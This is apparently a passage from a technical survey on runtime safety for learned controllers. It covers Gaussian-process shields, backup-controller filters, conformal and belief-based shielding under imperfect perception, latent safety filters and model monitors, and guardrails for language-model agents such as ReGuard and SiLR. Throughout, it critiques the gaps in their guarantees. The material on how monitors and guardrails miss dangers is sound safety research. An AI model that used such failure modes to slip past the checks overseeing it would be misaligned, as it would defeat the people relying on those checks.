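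The main results table in Goodall's paper lists lower bounds of 0.98 for the cart and obstacle tasks, which last 200 steps, and 0.90 for the two tasks that last 1,000. These bounds match a tolerance of 0.0001. The caption gives 0.00001, which would yield 0.998 and 0.99, but this is probably a misprint. The list of default settings has 0.0001, and the figure of 46,000 samples, which the paper also attributes to 0.00001, is right only for 0.0001. The smaller tolerance would require 460,000 samples. The bound of 0.99 for two road tasks of up to 200 steps fits neither tolerance.

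For unlimited time, Goodall suggests the tolerances $\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon/\big((t+1)^2\pi^2\big)$, which add up to $\varepsilon/6$. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the tolerance is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ after a thousand steps and $2 \times 10^{-15}$ after a million. The ellipsoids grow from 2.9 standard deviations at the first step to 5.9 after a thousand and 7.9 after a million, so the shield becomes stricter only gradually. But the guarantee depends on the extreme tails of a distribution that is only approximately normal, and nobody could collect enough data to check them.

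### Results on ten tasks

Goodall compared the shield with four other methods, over five training runs each. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian (PPO-Lag) are reinforcement learning methods that limit the average amount of unsafe behaviour. Model Predictive Shielding (MPS) and its extension DMPS are shields that need exact knowledge of a system without noise, so they ran on easier, noise-free versions of the tasks. The table gives the average reward at the end of training on six of the ten tasks. Where a method sometimes broke the limits, the share of safe runs is in brackets.

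| Task | Gaussian-process shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, reward for moving | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98.0%) | 171.0 (81.1%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88.4%) |
| One obstacle, harder position | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (93.9%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92.4%) | 33.4 (0%) |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 (97.4%) | 22.9 (0%) |
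| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (97.6%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield had no violations on any of the ten tasks at the end of training. Among the methods that were always safe, it had the highest reward on seven tasks, although two of these were ties and its lead on the obstacle tasks was smaller than the statistical error. Staying safe can reduce the reward. With the cart, PPO-Lag earned more than five times as much reward as the shield, but let the pole fall or the cart run off in about a fifth of its runs. When Goodall ran the trained networks without the shield, they were unsafe, so the safety came from the shield.

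Violations still occurred early in training with the shield, because the Gaussian processes had seen too little data to predict well. Goodall does not report how many. The algorithm also has to start with a batch of random experience before the models can predict anything. The theorem applies only once the predictions are reliable, so it does not cover this early period, when a robot learning in the real world is most likely to break something.

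Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables and three motors. It earns reward for staying upright and more for hopping forward. The shield kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps by intervening at every step, so the neural network never controlled it. This happened because the invariant set was so small that the shield treated almost every state as unrecoverable. The reward of 1,000 was one point per step for staying upright.

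### The assumptions

The theorem requires an invariant set, and computing one requires knowledge of the dynamics. For the cart, the backup controller's gains come from a linear approximation to the true equations, and a software package computes the invariant set from them. The Gaussian processes therefore replace only the part of the model that describes the return to safety.

For Hopper, the only evidence that the set is invariant comes from simulation. Goodall doubled the size parameter of an ellipsoid around the standing position, testing each size with 256 simulated runs, until a test failed. If all 256 runs succeed, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.2%, a much weaker guarantee than invariance. These experiments also left out disturbances.

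For the road and obstacle tasks, the equations in the appendix contradict the assumption. On the one-dimensional road, the invariant set is supposed to be every speed up to the limit of 0.01. At the limit, the linear backup lowers the speed by 0.00014 per step, while a disturbance can raise it by 0.001, so the system can exceed the limit on the next step even with the backup in charge. Braking at full force would lower the speed by 0.002, enough to keep it within the limit.

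In the obstacle tasks, the backup slows a moving point until it stops. The invariant set is supposed to be the whole state space, which includes the obstacles, although the theorem requires every state in the set to be safe. The backup also corrects only the point's speed, not its position, so a stopped point drifts. In the harder obstacle tasks, it typically drifts 0.08 units in 100 steps, in an arena 4 units wide. If it has stopped close to an obstacle, it may well drift into it. Nothing went wrong in the final tests on these six tasks, but the theorem does not explain why.

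The noise also has to be bounded. The disturbances in these tasks are bounded, but the sensor noise is normally distributed, and the backup acts on the sensor readings. A long enough series of very wrong readings would make it tip the pole over, so no set of upright positions is strictly invariant. Such readings are extremely unlikely with a standard deviation of 0.001, and a proof could assume the noise stays below some size and add the small probability of larger noise to the bound. Cameras and other complicated sensors make much larger errors.

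### Ellipsoids that are too small

Goodall's proof in the appendix relies on each ellipsoid containing at least a share $1-\varepsilon_t$ of the predicted distribution. The value 3.72 comes from the one-sided test for a single variable, which exceeds its mean by more than 3.72 standard deviations with probability 0.0001. An ellipsoid of the same size in several dimensions leaves out much more. In two dimensions it misses 0.1% of a normal distribution. In four dimensions, as for the cart, it misses

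$$e^{-z^2/2}\left(1 + \frac{z^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.8\% ,$$

which is about 80 times the stated tolerance. In Hopper's 11 dimensions it misses 24%. (The appendix lists a $z$ of 3.82 as the default, which would still leave out 0.6% in four dimensions.)

The actual risk is smaller than these figures. If an ellipsoid lies entirely on one side of a flat limit, a normally distributed state has at most a 0.01% chance of crossing that limit. The cart has four such limits, so the chance of breaking any of them at one predicted step is at most 0.04%. The same argument works for a convex obstacle, because a flat plane fits between it and the ellipsoid. The argument helps less with the invariant set, which can have many faces.

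The proof also treats each predicted step separately, whereas a recoverable state requires the whole path to stay within the limits. Over 20 predicted steps, an error of 0.8% per step could add up to 16% per decision in the worst case, which would make the guarantee for a 200-step run meaningless. The actual error is probably much smaller, since most ellipsoids on most paths are far from any limit, but the theorem does not establish the bound of 0.98.

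This error is easy to correct. In four dimensions, ellipsoids of 5.5 standard deviations would cover a 20-step path with a total error of 0.0001. They would be about 50% wider than the present ones, so the backup would take over more often.

The correction still assumes that the predicted distributions are normal. Goodall tested this by drawing 5,000 samples from the learned model at each predicted step. The samples for the cart passed at 19 of the 22 steps listed. Those for the first obstacle task failed at 13 of 21 steps, including every step from the twelfth on, and the other obstacle tasks did about as badly. Goodall describes the deviations as mostly negligible. They are small, and a test with 5,000 samples detects small deviations, but a slight skew matters most in the far tail, where it can make an event with a probability of 0.0001 several times more likely. The samples also come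 from the Gaussian processes, so the test does not check their predictions against the real system.

The guarantee also assumes that the predictions are *calibrated*, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the real next state differs from the prediction by at most some multiple $\beta$ of the model's stated uncertainty. This adds up to $\delta$ to the probability that the guarantee fails. Goodall gives no value for $\delta$, and the bounds in the results table leave it out. The theory has a formula for $\beta$, but the ellipsoids use a fixed value of 3.72 instead.

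### How often the backup takes over

Hopper shows that a shield can be perfectly safe but useless, so the share of steps at which the network keeps control is a better measure than safety alone. This share depends mainly on the backup and the invariant set. A longer prediction also increases it by giving the backup more time to return, but Goodall finds that the benefit levels off while the computing time keeps growing in proportion to the prediction length.

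*Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lets the risk allowed at each step vary. In its Safe-visor architecture, a *supervisor* checks the network's actions and a *safety advisor* serves as the backup. At each step, the supervisor multiplies the probability that the system has stayed safe so far by the probability that the advisor would keep it safe for the rest of the run if the network's action went through. It accepts the action if the product is above a set level, such as 99%. A safe stretch therefore leaves more room for a risky action later, which a fixed tolerance per step would not allow. The supervisor can also enforce rules that depend on history, and the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the disturbances, provided they are bounded.

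In their experiment, a neural network steered a drone that had to stay within half a metre of a moving ground vehicle, in each of two directions, for one minute with 99% probability. In 10,000 simulated runs, the supervisor accepted more than 92% of the network's actions and the drone never broke the limits, but it also stayed within them without the supervisor. The real drone always broke the limits when the network flew it alone. With the supervisor it always stayed within them, but the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the network's actions in one direction and 8% in the other, so the advisor was flying the drone almost all the time. Zhong and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the real machine and the training simulation, which left out noise and disturbances.

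This method requires the designer to know the dynamics and the noise and to divide the state space into cells. The drone needed 2,001 cells for each direction, and computing the two advisors took 1.2 and 5.2 hours. A check then took about 4 milliseconds. In their 2021 paper, Zhong and colleagues reduced a model of two cars from three variables to one, which cut the number of cells from a million to 101 and the memory required from 149,000 gigabytes to under 2 megabytes.

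The timing of the switch also causes needless interventions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters for systems without noise. MPS lets the main controller act for one short interval if the backup could take over safely right after it, which is also Goodall's rule. Gatekeeper looks for the longest time the main controller can run before a safe switch to the backup, so it accepts every state that MPS accepts, and also those from which a switch would be unsafe now but safe a few seconds later. The third filter, Backup CBF, builds a barrier function from the backup's predicted path.

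In one simulation, a robot had to travel down a narrow corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller's job was to drive to the only shelter, a pocket in the side wall. The main controller was in charge 55% of the time with MPS, 29% with Backup CBF, and 87.5% with gatekeeper. With MPS and Backup CBF, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal, while with gatekeeper it hid once and then got through. On a simulated highway, gatekeeper never intervened, while the other two made the car change lanes to avoid a vehicle that was not in its way.

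Noise makes this improvement harder to obtain because Gatekeeper has to predict several seconds of the main controller's behaviour, and the uncertainty grows over that time. Goodall's formulas also work only for simple controllers, such as linear ones. To predict a neural network controller's behaviour more than one step ahead, the shield would have to go back to sampling.

All these shields require the failure states to be known in advance. On unfamiliar ground, it is not known which slopes are too loose for a rover to cross. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to learn a hazard level for each state, and assumes that this level cannot change faster than a known rate. If the hazard at a visited spot is 2, the limit is 5 and the rate is 1 per metre, everything within 3 metres is safe. The rover may enter such a state only if it can get there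 from its present safe region, and has a guaranteed way back to its starting region, entirely through states already known to be safe. This method needs no fixed backup controller, but it assumes that the probabilities of the rover's random movements are known, whereas Goodall's shield has to learn them.

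## Recognising danger through imperfect perception

The shield in the previous section looks up whether the present state is recoverable, but it only has an estimate of that state. Suppose the car is again driving at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and the shield permits a short acceleration if the wall is at least 43.3 metres away. The wall is 41 metres away, but the camera software reports 44. The car accelerates for a tenth of a second and now has 39 metres left, though it needs 41.2 to stop. Even if every later reading is perfect and the backup brakes at once, it has started too late and the car hits the wall at 4.7 metres per second, although the proof about the backup is still correct.

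*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, requires runtime protection to detect a problem while intervention is still possible. It adds that detection alone cannot prevent harm, and that one faulty sensor can invalidate both the check and the fallback. This can happen when the backup steers by the same camera as the network.

### A set of candidate states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield for systems that perceive through a neural network. The test case is an aircraft that must follow the centreline of a taxiway. It can be in any of five positions across the taxiway and have any of three headings, which gives 15 states, and the network estimates the current state from a camera image. The controller can command left, straight or right, but in 10% of cases wind or a faulty actuator changes the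 command to one of the other two. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

The network's best estimate of the state is sometimes wrong, and the probability it assigns to that estimate can be wrong too. *Conformal prediction* replaces the estimate with a set of candidate states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, called the *coverage level*.

1. Collect *calibration data*, which are images with known true states that played no part in training.
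2. Give each image a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and choose a threshold. Scarbro and colleagues had 825 calibration images, so for 99% coverage the threshold is the 818th smallest score.
4. For a new image, the candidate set contains every state whose score would be at or below the threshold.

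The third step relies on the new image coming from the same source as the calibration images. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 826 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 818 with probability 818/826, or 99.03%. This holds however good the network is, although a poor network produces large sets. The required condition is *exchangeability*, which means that any of the 826 images could equally well have been the new one.

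Coverage is also an average over all images, so it can be high even when a shield is unreliable in the states where it is needed. For example, if the aircraft is at the edge of the taxiway in 2% of images, and the sets miss the true state in half of those and in no others, coverage is still 99%.

### An action that suits every candidate

Scarbro and colleagues first compute a shield for an aircraft with perfect perception. For each state and action, they find the lowest probability of failure over the next five steps that any later controller could achieve. The shield allows the action if this risk is at most $\lambda$. With imperfect perception, the shield allows only actions that it would allow in every candidate state.

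Sometimes no action passes the shield's check. If the aircraft is at the left edge and pointing left, only a right turn can keep it on the taxiway. If it is at the left edge and pointing right, another right turn takes it past the heading limit. When the candidate set contains both states, no command is safe in both, and the aircraft is *stuck*. Scarbro and colleagues end the run there. They suggest halting, taking another image or calling a human, but they don't model any of these, so their shield can't return the aircraft to safety on its own.

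Scarbro and colleagues aim for a *local guarantee* that, with probability at least 99%, any action the shield allows would leave some controller with perfect perception able to keep the risk below $\lambda$. They claim this kind of safety in the abstract but leave the proof to future work. The shield allows only actions that are allowed in every candidate state, so the guarantee would hold if the candidate set contained the true state with at least 99% probability. However, the calibration images do not come from a shielded aircraft, which visits the states in different proportions, so exchangeability fails and that probability is not assured. Scarbro and colleagues propose to collect new images with the shield running, recalibrate and repeat, but they have not yet tried this.

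Another gap would remain even with better calibration data. The aircraft acts only on images for which the shield allows at least one action, and misses may be more common among these images than among all images. If 1% of all images are misses, the shield blocks every action on half the images, and all the misses are in the other half, then 2% of the actions follow a miss.

The *global guarantee* concerns a whole run, and Scarbro and colleagues prove it only for perfect perception. If the system starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, it fails within $n$ steps with probability at most

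$$1-(1-\lambda)^n .$$

At the strictest setting in their experiments, $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound for 30 steps is 96%. They give an example that reaches the bound exactly, so no better formula exists for systems in general. A bound of 1% over 30 steps would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.0003. The aircraft pointing left at the left edge could not meet that requirement, since even the right command fails at least 10% of the time.

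The assumption that the system never gets stuck is also strong. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the shield allows an action that leads to a perfectly safe state 1% of the time and otherwise to a state with an unavoidable risk of 10.1%, because the average risk is just under 10%. The system then gets stuck 99% of the time. Scarbro and colleagues construct a system in which this probability is arbitrarily close to 1.

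The experiments used 5,500 camera images from a simulated robot placed at random spots on a taxiway. Outcomes were then calculated for runs of up to 30 steps at coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. Higher coverage made failure less likely and getting stuck more likely. The baseline, which used the network's single best guess with the perfect-perception shield, failed more often in general but never got stuck. The conformal shield completed more runs than the baseline at 95% coverage and fewer at the higher levels. The higher levels may still be the better choice for a taxiing aircraft, because it can stop.

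The calculation estimates how often each candidate set occurs in each state from 825 test images, or about 55 per state if they are evenly spread. Even if there were no misses among 55 images, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate in that state would be 5.3%, so the calculated failure probabilities are rough.

### A thousand images

If a controller predicts a set of possible states from each image, and each set has a 99% chance of containing the true state, the sets will miss the true state ten times on average over 1,000 images. If the misses are independent, the chance of no misses is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. To limit the chance of any miss to 1% by adding up the risks across images, each set would need 99.999% coverage, which takes at least 99,999 calibration images.

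Most misses are harmless. An aircraft heading straight in the middle of the taxiway can safely take any action, so it hardly matters if the set contains the wrong neighbouring position. Near the edge, the action may still happen to be right, and if it isn't, the next image may correct the error while the aircraft can still recover.

How much the next image helps depends on why the system missed the danger in the first one. Suppose the system has a 1% chance of missing the danger in the first image, and it fails if it misses three times in a row during an excursion. If the misses are independent and each has the same 1% chance, this happens in one excursion in a million. But if low sun causes the first miss, the next image will probably have the same problem. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, three in a row happen in 0.81% of excursions, and the chance of at least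 one failure over 100 excursions is 56%.

So a bound on harm requires the probability of a miss in each dangerous state, given what the system has already missed, and the probability that the action taken after a miss makes the system unrecoverable. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) bases its guarantee on the second event, counting an error only when the system carries out a proposed action that is not viable. Because the set of admitted actions can be empty, it also treats the fallback as a separate mode with its own certificate, which the stuck aircraft lacks.

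### Using earlier images

The aircraft moves sideways by at most one position per step. If it was on the centreline a moment ago, it can't be at the edge now, whatever the current image looks like. The conformal shield doesn't account for this because it uses only the latest image.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) keep a *belief*, the probability of each state given all the images and actions so far. They estimate how often the network produces each output in each state. These rates stay the same when the controller visits the states in different proportions, a change that breaks the conformal guarantee. Because the data are finite, they use a confidence interval for each rate and obtain a range of beliefs.

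In their example, there are two states, and the belief in the first is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in the first state is lowest when the old belief is 0.4 and the output's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. The weights of the two states are then $0.4 \cdot 0.7 = 0.28$ and $0.6 \cdot 0.4 = 0.24$, so the new belief is $0.28/0.52$, or about 0.54. The highest possible new belief is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in the first state, a shield that requires a probability of 0.6 blocks it, because the shield uses the lowest belief.

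This guarantee holds given the whole history, so it also holds when the aircraft acts on only some of its images. It fails if the rates move outside their intervals, for instance because rain covers the lens. Computing a range that is certain to contain every possible belief was feasible only for the smaller of the four test problems. A version based on sampling, which needs less computation, handled larger ones but without the guarantee.

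### States that look the same

Many robots now plan with a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the *latent*, and predicts how the latent will change. A *latent safety filter* reads the same latent and replaces dangerous actions with a backup. If a safe state and a dangerous one have the same latent, the filter treats them alike and is wrong about one of them. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows experimentally that the resulting controllers can be unsafe.

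A filter can avoid the danger by refusing the action in both states, but it then refuses safe actions too. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this loss in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group recorded actions with known outcomes into cells, each containing similar actions with similar latents. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to avoid accepting any dangerous action in the data, since it can refuse a dangerous action only by refusing the whole cell.

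In their experiment, a planner pushes a ball through a simulated U-shaped maze that contains a block in a random place. The ball's position and speed are known, but the block appears only in the camera images. The backup is to brake, and an action is dangerous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows. They compared three designs. In the first, the filter uses the world model's latent. In the second, the world model also learns to predict which actions are dangerous. In the third, a separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels, produces the filter's latent.

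They set each filter's threshold by conformal calibration on 598 dangerous actions, so that it would accept at most 2% of new ones.

| | World model's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
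| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters are close to the 2% limit overall, but the first accepts 15.3% of the actions that are dangerous because of the block. It stays close to the limit because walls cause most of the accidents and it recognises those. Mootz and colleagues also rendered 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same action is dangerous in one and safe in the other. The first filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The separate encoder distinguished the two scenes in 86% of pairs. The block was visible in the images, but the world model had learned to predict its own latent, which it could do well without keeping information about the block.

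A better encoder can recover information that the world model discards, but information missing from the camera images has to come from another sensor or, as in Scarbro and Mangal's shield, from the system's earlier observations.

The overlap is best read as a comparison between latents because it depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells, it falls to 84–86% for the first design and 37% for the third. The trained filters can also distinguish actions within a cell, which is why the first refuses only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%. How many safe actions a filter refuses also depends on more than the information it receives. A filter of the same type that was given the block's exact position refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the filter on the safety latent.

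Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, and 48% of all its runs ended in a collision. With the filter that used the separate encoder, it reached as many goals and collided in 7% of runs. The other two filters led to even fewer collisions, but mostly because they kept the ball from getting anywhere. Mootz and colleagues prove that a calibrated filter leaves the recoverable states with probability at most 2% in one step, provided that braking works from every recoverable state. Over the 60 actions of a run, these one-step bounds add up to more than 100%. Even the one-step bound may not apply to the planner, because the calibration data consist of random actions, whereas the planner chooses its actions deliberately.

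### Noticing that the model is wrong

A system can know its state exactly and still be in danger because its model of the world is wrong. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) points out that verification traditionally assumes the model matches reality. Zhong and colleagues suspected such a mismatch when their drone stayed within its limits in simulation but not in reality.

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, check their model while the system runs. Their method, *Justified Speculative Control*, starts from a model they proved safe with a theorem prover. The proof covers a set of permitted actions in each state, and a reinforcement learner chooses among them. In their example, a car follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its speed. At every step, the *model monitor* tests whether the last change of state fits the model's equations, and the *controller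 monitor* tests whether a proposed action is in the proved set. The learner may take only proved actions as long as the model monitor passes. If the model monitor fails, the learner may take any action.

Fulton and Platzer remove the restriction when the model makes a wrong prediction, because the permitted actions are safe only according to that model. In a variant, the learner also gets a reward for moving back towards states that fit the model, but there is no proof that it will reach them.

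Their theorem proves that every state the system reaches is safe, even during learning, if the model describes the environment accurately. If a mismatch occurs, the states before it were still safe, but nothing is proved about the states after it. The proof can start afresh only if the system is in a state that satisfies the proof's starting condition and the model is accurate from then on. For the cars, this condition is that the gap is long enough to brake in. Suppose they are closing at 10 metres per second and the follower can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres. If an unexplained jump cuts the gap from 11 metres to 9, the model monitor detects it immediately, but a collision is already unavoidable. From the next step on, the changes may fit the model perfectly, so the monitor passes again.

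Fulton and Platzer tested the learned controllers from 12,848 starting positions. With an accurate model and 1,000 training steps, the ordinary reinforcement learning controller crashed from 10,644 of them and theirs from none. But their controller fell too far behind the other car from 12,559 positions and followed it properly from only 289. They then made the gap shrink by 2 units at random with 5% probability. Their controller crashed from three to seven positions, depending on the length of training, while the ordinary one crashed from over 10,500. At 50% probability, their controller crashed from 41 positions and the variant with the extra reward from 34, a difference small enough to be chance.

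All of this assumes that the system observes its state exactly. If the taxiing aircraft's system misread a camera image, the error would look like an impossible jump. If it misread one image in a hundred, the model monitor would raise about ten or more false alarms in 1,000 steps, and each would stop restricting the learner to actions that have been proved safe.

The cars' model rules out such a jump, so a single observation can contradict it. A model with random noise rules out much less. The delivery robot described earlier slips with probability 0.1 on a dry floor and 0.2 on a wet one. One slip doesn't show that the floor is wet, so a monitor has to accumulate evidence without raising a false alarm merely because it runs for a long time. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives a guarantee that covers the whole run, even if the run never ends. According to the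 paper, earlier monitors that estimate the probabilities separately in each state need many visits to the same state before they can detect a small error.

The maximal inequality gives a simple monitor with such a guarantee. The monitor keeps a number that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 2 whenever the robot slips and by 8/9 whenever it doesn't. These factors are the probabilities of each outcome on a wet floor divided by those on a dry floor. On a dry floor the average factor is $0.1 \cdot 2 + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac89 = 1$, so the number is a nonnegative supermartingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. On a wet floor it grows by about 4.5% per step and reaches 100 after roughly 100 steps.

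If the monitor learns only from steps taken off the lane, those 100 steps amount to about 60 excursions, and the robot has a roughly even chance of falling down the stairs before the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold from 100 to 10 would halve the wait but raise the limit on the probability of a false alarm from 1% to 10%.

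## Language-model agents that recover instead of refusing

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model chooses each action. The model reads a text description of the situation and writes a command, such as a web search, a payment or a steering instruction. Software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes the next command.

The guarantees in the earlier sections are hard to extend to such agents. A language model usually samples its output at random, so the same text can lead to different commands on different runs. The state consists of everything the model has read and written so far and whatever its commands have changed, such as files, shopping carts and bank balances. Nobody has equations for how this state evolves, and it has far too many variables to cover with a grid.

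Most protections for language models are *guardrails*, runtime checks that block an output if it looks harmful. Blocking works when someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, because not answering harms nobody. It can fail when an agent is in the middle of a task. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an agent steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to act would cause a crash.

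### A learned measure of how close failure will come

Pandya and colleagues train a guardrail that works like the shields and backup controllers described earlier, except that it learns both the check and the backup. Its only input is text, and its *latent state* $z$ is the language model's internal encoding of recent observations and actions. They define failure as a set of outcomes in the world, not in the text, such as a collision or a bank balance below the user's monthly living costs. A *margin* $\ell(s)$ measures how far the true state $s$ is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred.

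The *safety value* of a latent state is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the agent does its best to avoid failure from then on:

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi} \, \min_{t \ge 0} \, \ell(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all the ways the agent could act. Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall, and the best possible steering would bring it within 2 metres. The value is then 2, although the present margin is 30. If every way of steering ends in the wall, the value is negative.

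Reinforcement learning estimates a version of this value for each action, $Q(z,a)$. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, whereas this method keeps track of the worst margin:

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\} .$$

Here $s'$ and $z'$ are the next states, and $\gamma = 0.99$ is a discount that makes the learning converge. When the agent proposes an action with a positive $Q$, the guardrail allows it. Otherwise, the guardrail substitutes the action its own learned policy selects. The guardrail does not need access to the agent's internals, so the same guardrail can protect different models.

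The discount makes the guardrail underestimate distant failures. If the margin is 5 until an unavoidable failure with a margin of −1, the formula gives a positive value when the failure is 20 or more actions away. Randomness causes a worse problem, because the method then averages $V$ over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and, with probability 0.1, to a state with value −1 from which failure is certain. The average is 8.9, so the guardrail would approve the action. Clark's barrier theorem failed for a similar reason, since an average can be high even when the risk is large.

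### Driving, giving advice and shopping

The driving simulation has no randomness, so the averaging does no harm. A car moves at a constant 10 metres per second past two round obstacles. Every half second, a language model reads a description of the car's position and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The guardrail, ReGuard, is a small Llama model with one billion parameters, which Pandya and colleagues trained for 66 hours on one graphics card. The table shows how often each controller, driving the whole way by itself, reached the goal and how often it hit an obstacle or left the track.

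| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Small network given the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Small Llama trained to copy that network | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small Llama trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion parameters | 22.3% | 72.5% |

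Even the controller with the exact state failed in 13.2% of runs, probably because failure is unavoidable from some starting positions. ReGuard, using only text, came within eight percentage points of that controller's success rate. The large models were not trained for the task, and newer ones may drive much better.

ReGuard was weaker as a monitor. It approved 99% of the actions after which its own backup policy could keep the car safe, but it flagged only 56% of the actions after which the backup failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its own ability to recover.

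They also used ReGuard as a shield for three language-model agents of different sizes, and compared it with a monitor in the style of LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail model. This monitor predicts whether the next step will cause a crash, and stops the simulation if so. It had the lowest failure rate because stopping the simulation prevents the crash, but its agents reached the goal no more often than unprotected ones. Giving the monitor a good backup policy hardly helped, because it detected danger too late for the car to steer away. The car has a turning radius of 12 metres and travels 5 metres between decisions, so it can move sideways by only about a metre in one step. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents.

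In another test, the guardrail could only give advice to a simulated driver, played by a second language model. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct manoeuvre, and ReGuard had to put it into words. With an ordinary driver, advice given only when the monitor detected danger cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that did the opposite of any advice that did not sound urgent, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write in capitals. Its training rewarded any advice that kept the car safe, without checking whether it was accurate, which would matter more with human drivers.

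The shopping experiment is much smaller, with only eight starting carts. The agent had to bring each cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven carts, and the untrained version of ReGuard's model succeeded from five. Eight carts are too few to establish a difference. Removing the five most expensive items is always the best plan, so a few lines of ordinary code would do at least as well.

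Pandya and colleagues state that they do not prove a formal guarantee. Their definitions come from control theory, but the evidence for the guardrail is its performance in simulation, and training it requires a simulator that correctly identifies real harm.

### Starting with overloaded power lines

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses recovery after prevention has already failed. A language-model agent takes over a simulated power grid with several overloaded lines, and fixing them usually takes more than one action. The first action of a three-step repair leaves the grid unsafe, so a gate that admits only actions leading to a safe state blocks it, and the repair never starts.

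Their method, SiLR, works as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action, such as changing the output of a generator.
2. The verifier applies the action to a copy of the simulator and computes the resulting load on every line. This takes at most 30 milliseconds.
3. The verifier rejects the action if any new line becomes overloaded.
4. It also rejects the action if the overload on any line grows by more than 5%, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.
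5. If the action passes, the agent carries it out in the live system. Otherwise the agent proposes another, with up to three attempts per step.

A simpler gate that admits any action that doesn't raise the total overload would allow some actions that endanger individual lines. Suppose two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line is now close to failing. Similarly, replacing one overload of 2 with two overloads of 0.9 lowers the total but endangers a second line.

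Zhou and colleagues prove that no other single score avoids the problem. Suppose state A has one overload of 2 and state B has two overloads of 0.9. Moving from A to B overloads a new line, and moving from B to A more than doubles an existing overload, so a sound gate must reject both moves. But under any score, at least one of the two moves does not raise the score, so a gate that relies on it admits at least one bad move. Weighted sums, the largest single overload and the number of overloaded lines all have this defect.

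The agent can also get stuck when the total-score gate accepts a poor action, because it then has to continue from the resulting state, whereas after a rejection it tries something else from the same state. In one such case, a separate planner still cleared every overload from the state where the agent had stopped, so the grid was recoverable.

The main benchmark has 24 grid scenarios that require several actions, with five runs of each.

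| Gate | Full recoveries |
|---|---|
| Admits only safe end states | 0 of 120 |
| Total score, with 5% slack | 96 of 120 |
| Rejects new overloads only | 113 of 120 |
| SiLR | 120 of 120 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise a subset of three scenarios, in which the total-score gate recovered 9 of 21 runs and SiLR recovered all 21. The gap over the full benchmark is smaller but still clear. The five runs of a scenario are close to repeats, because the simulator is deterministic and the model always chose its most likely output. If we count the 24 scenarios instead of the runs, a perfect record is consistent with a true success rate as low as 88%. The benchmark also includes only scenarios that a planner could fully repair, and the planner left some overload in 252 of the 600 scenarios that Zhou and colleagues generated.

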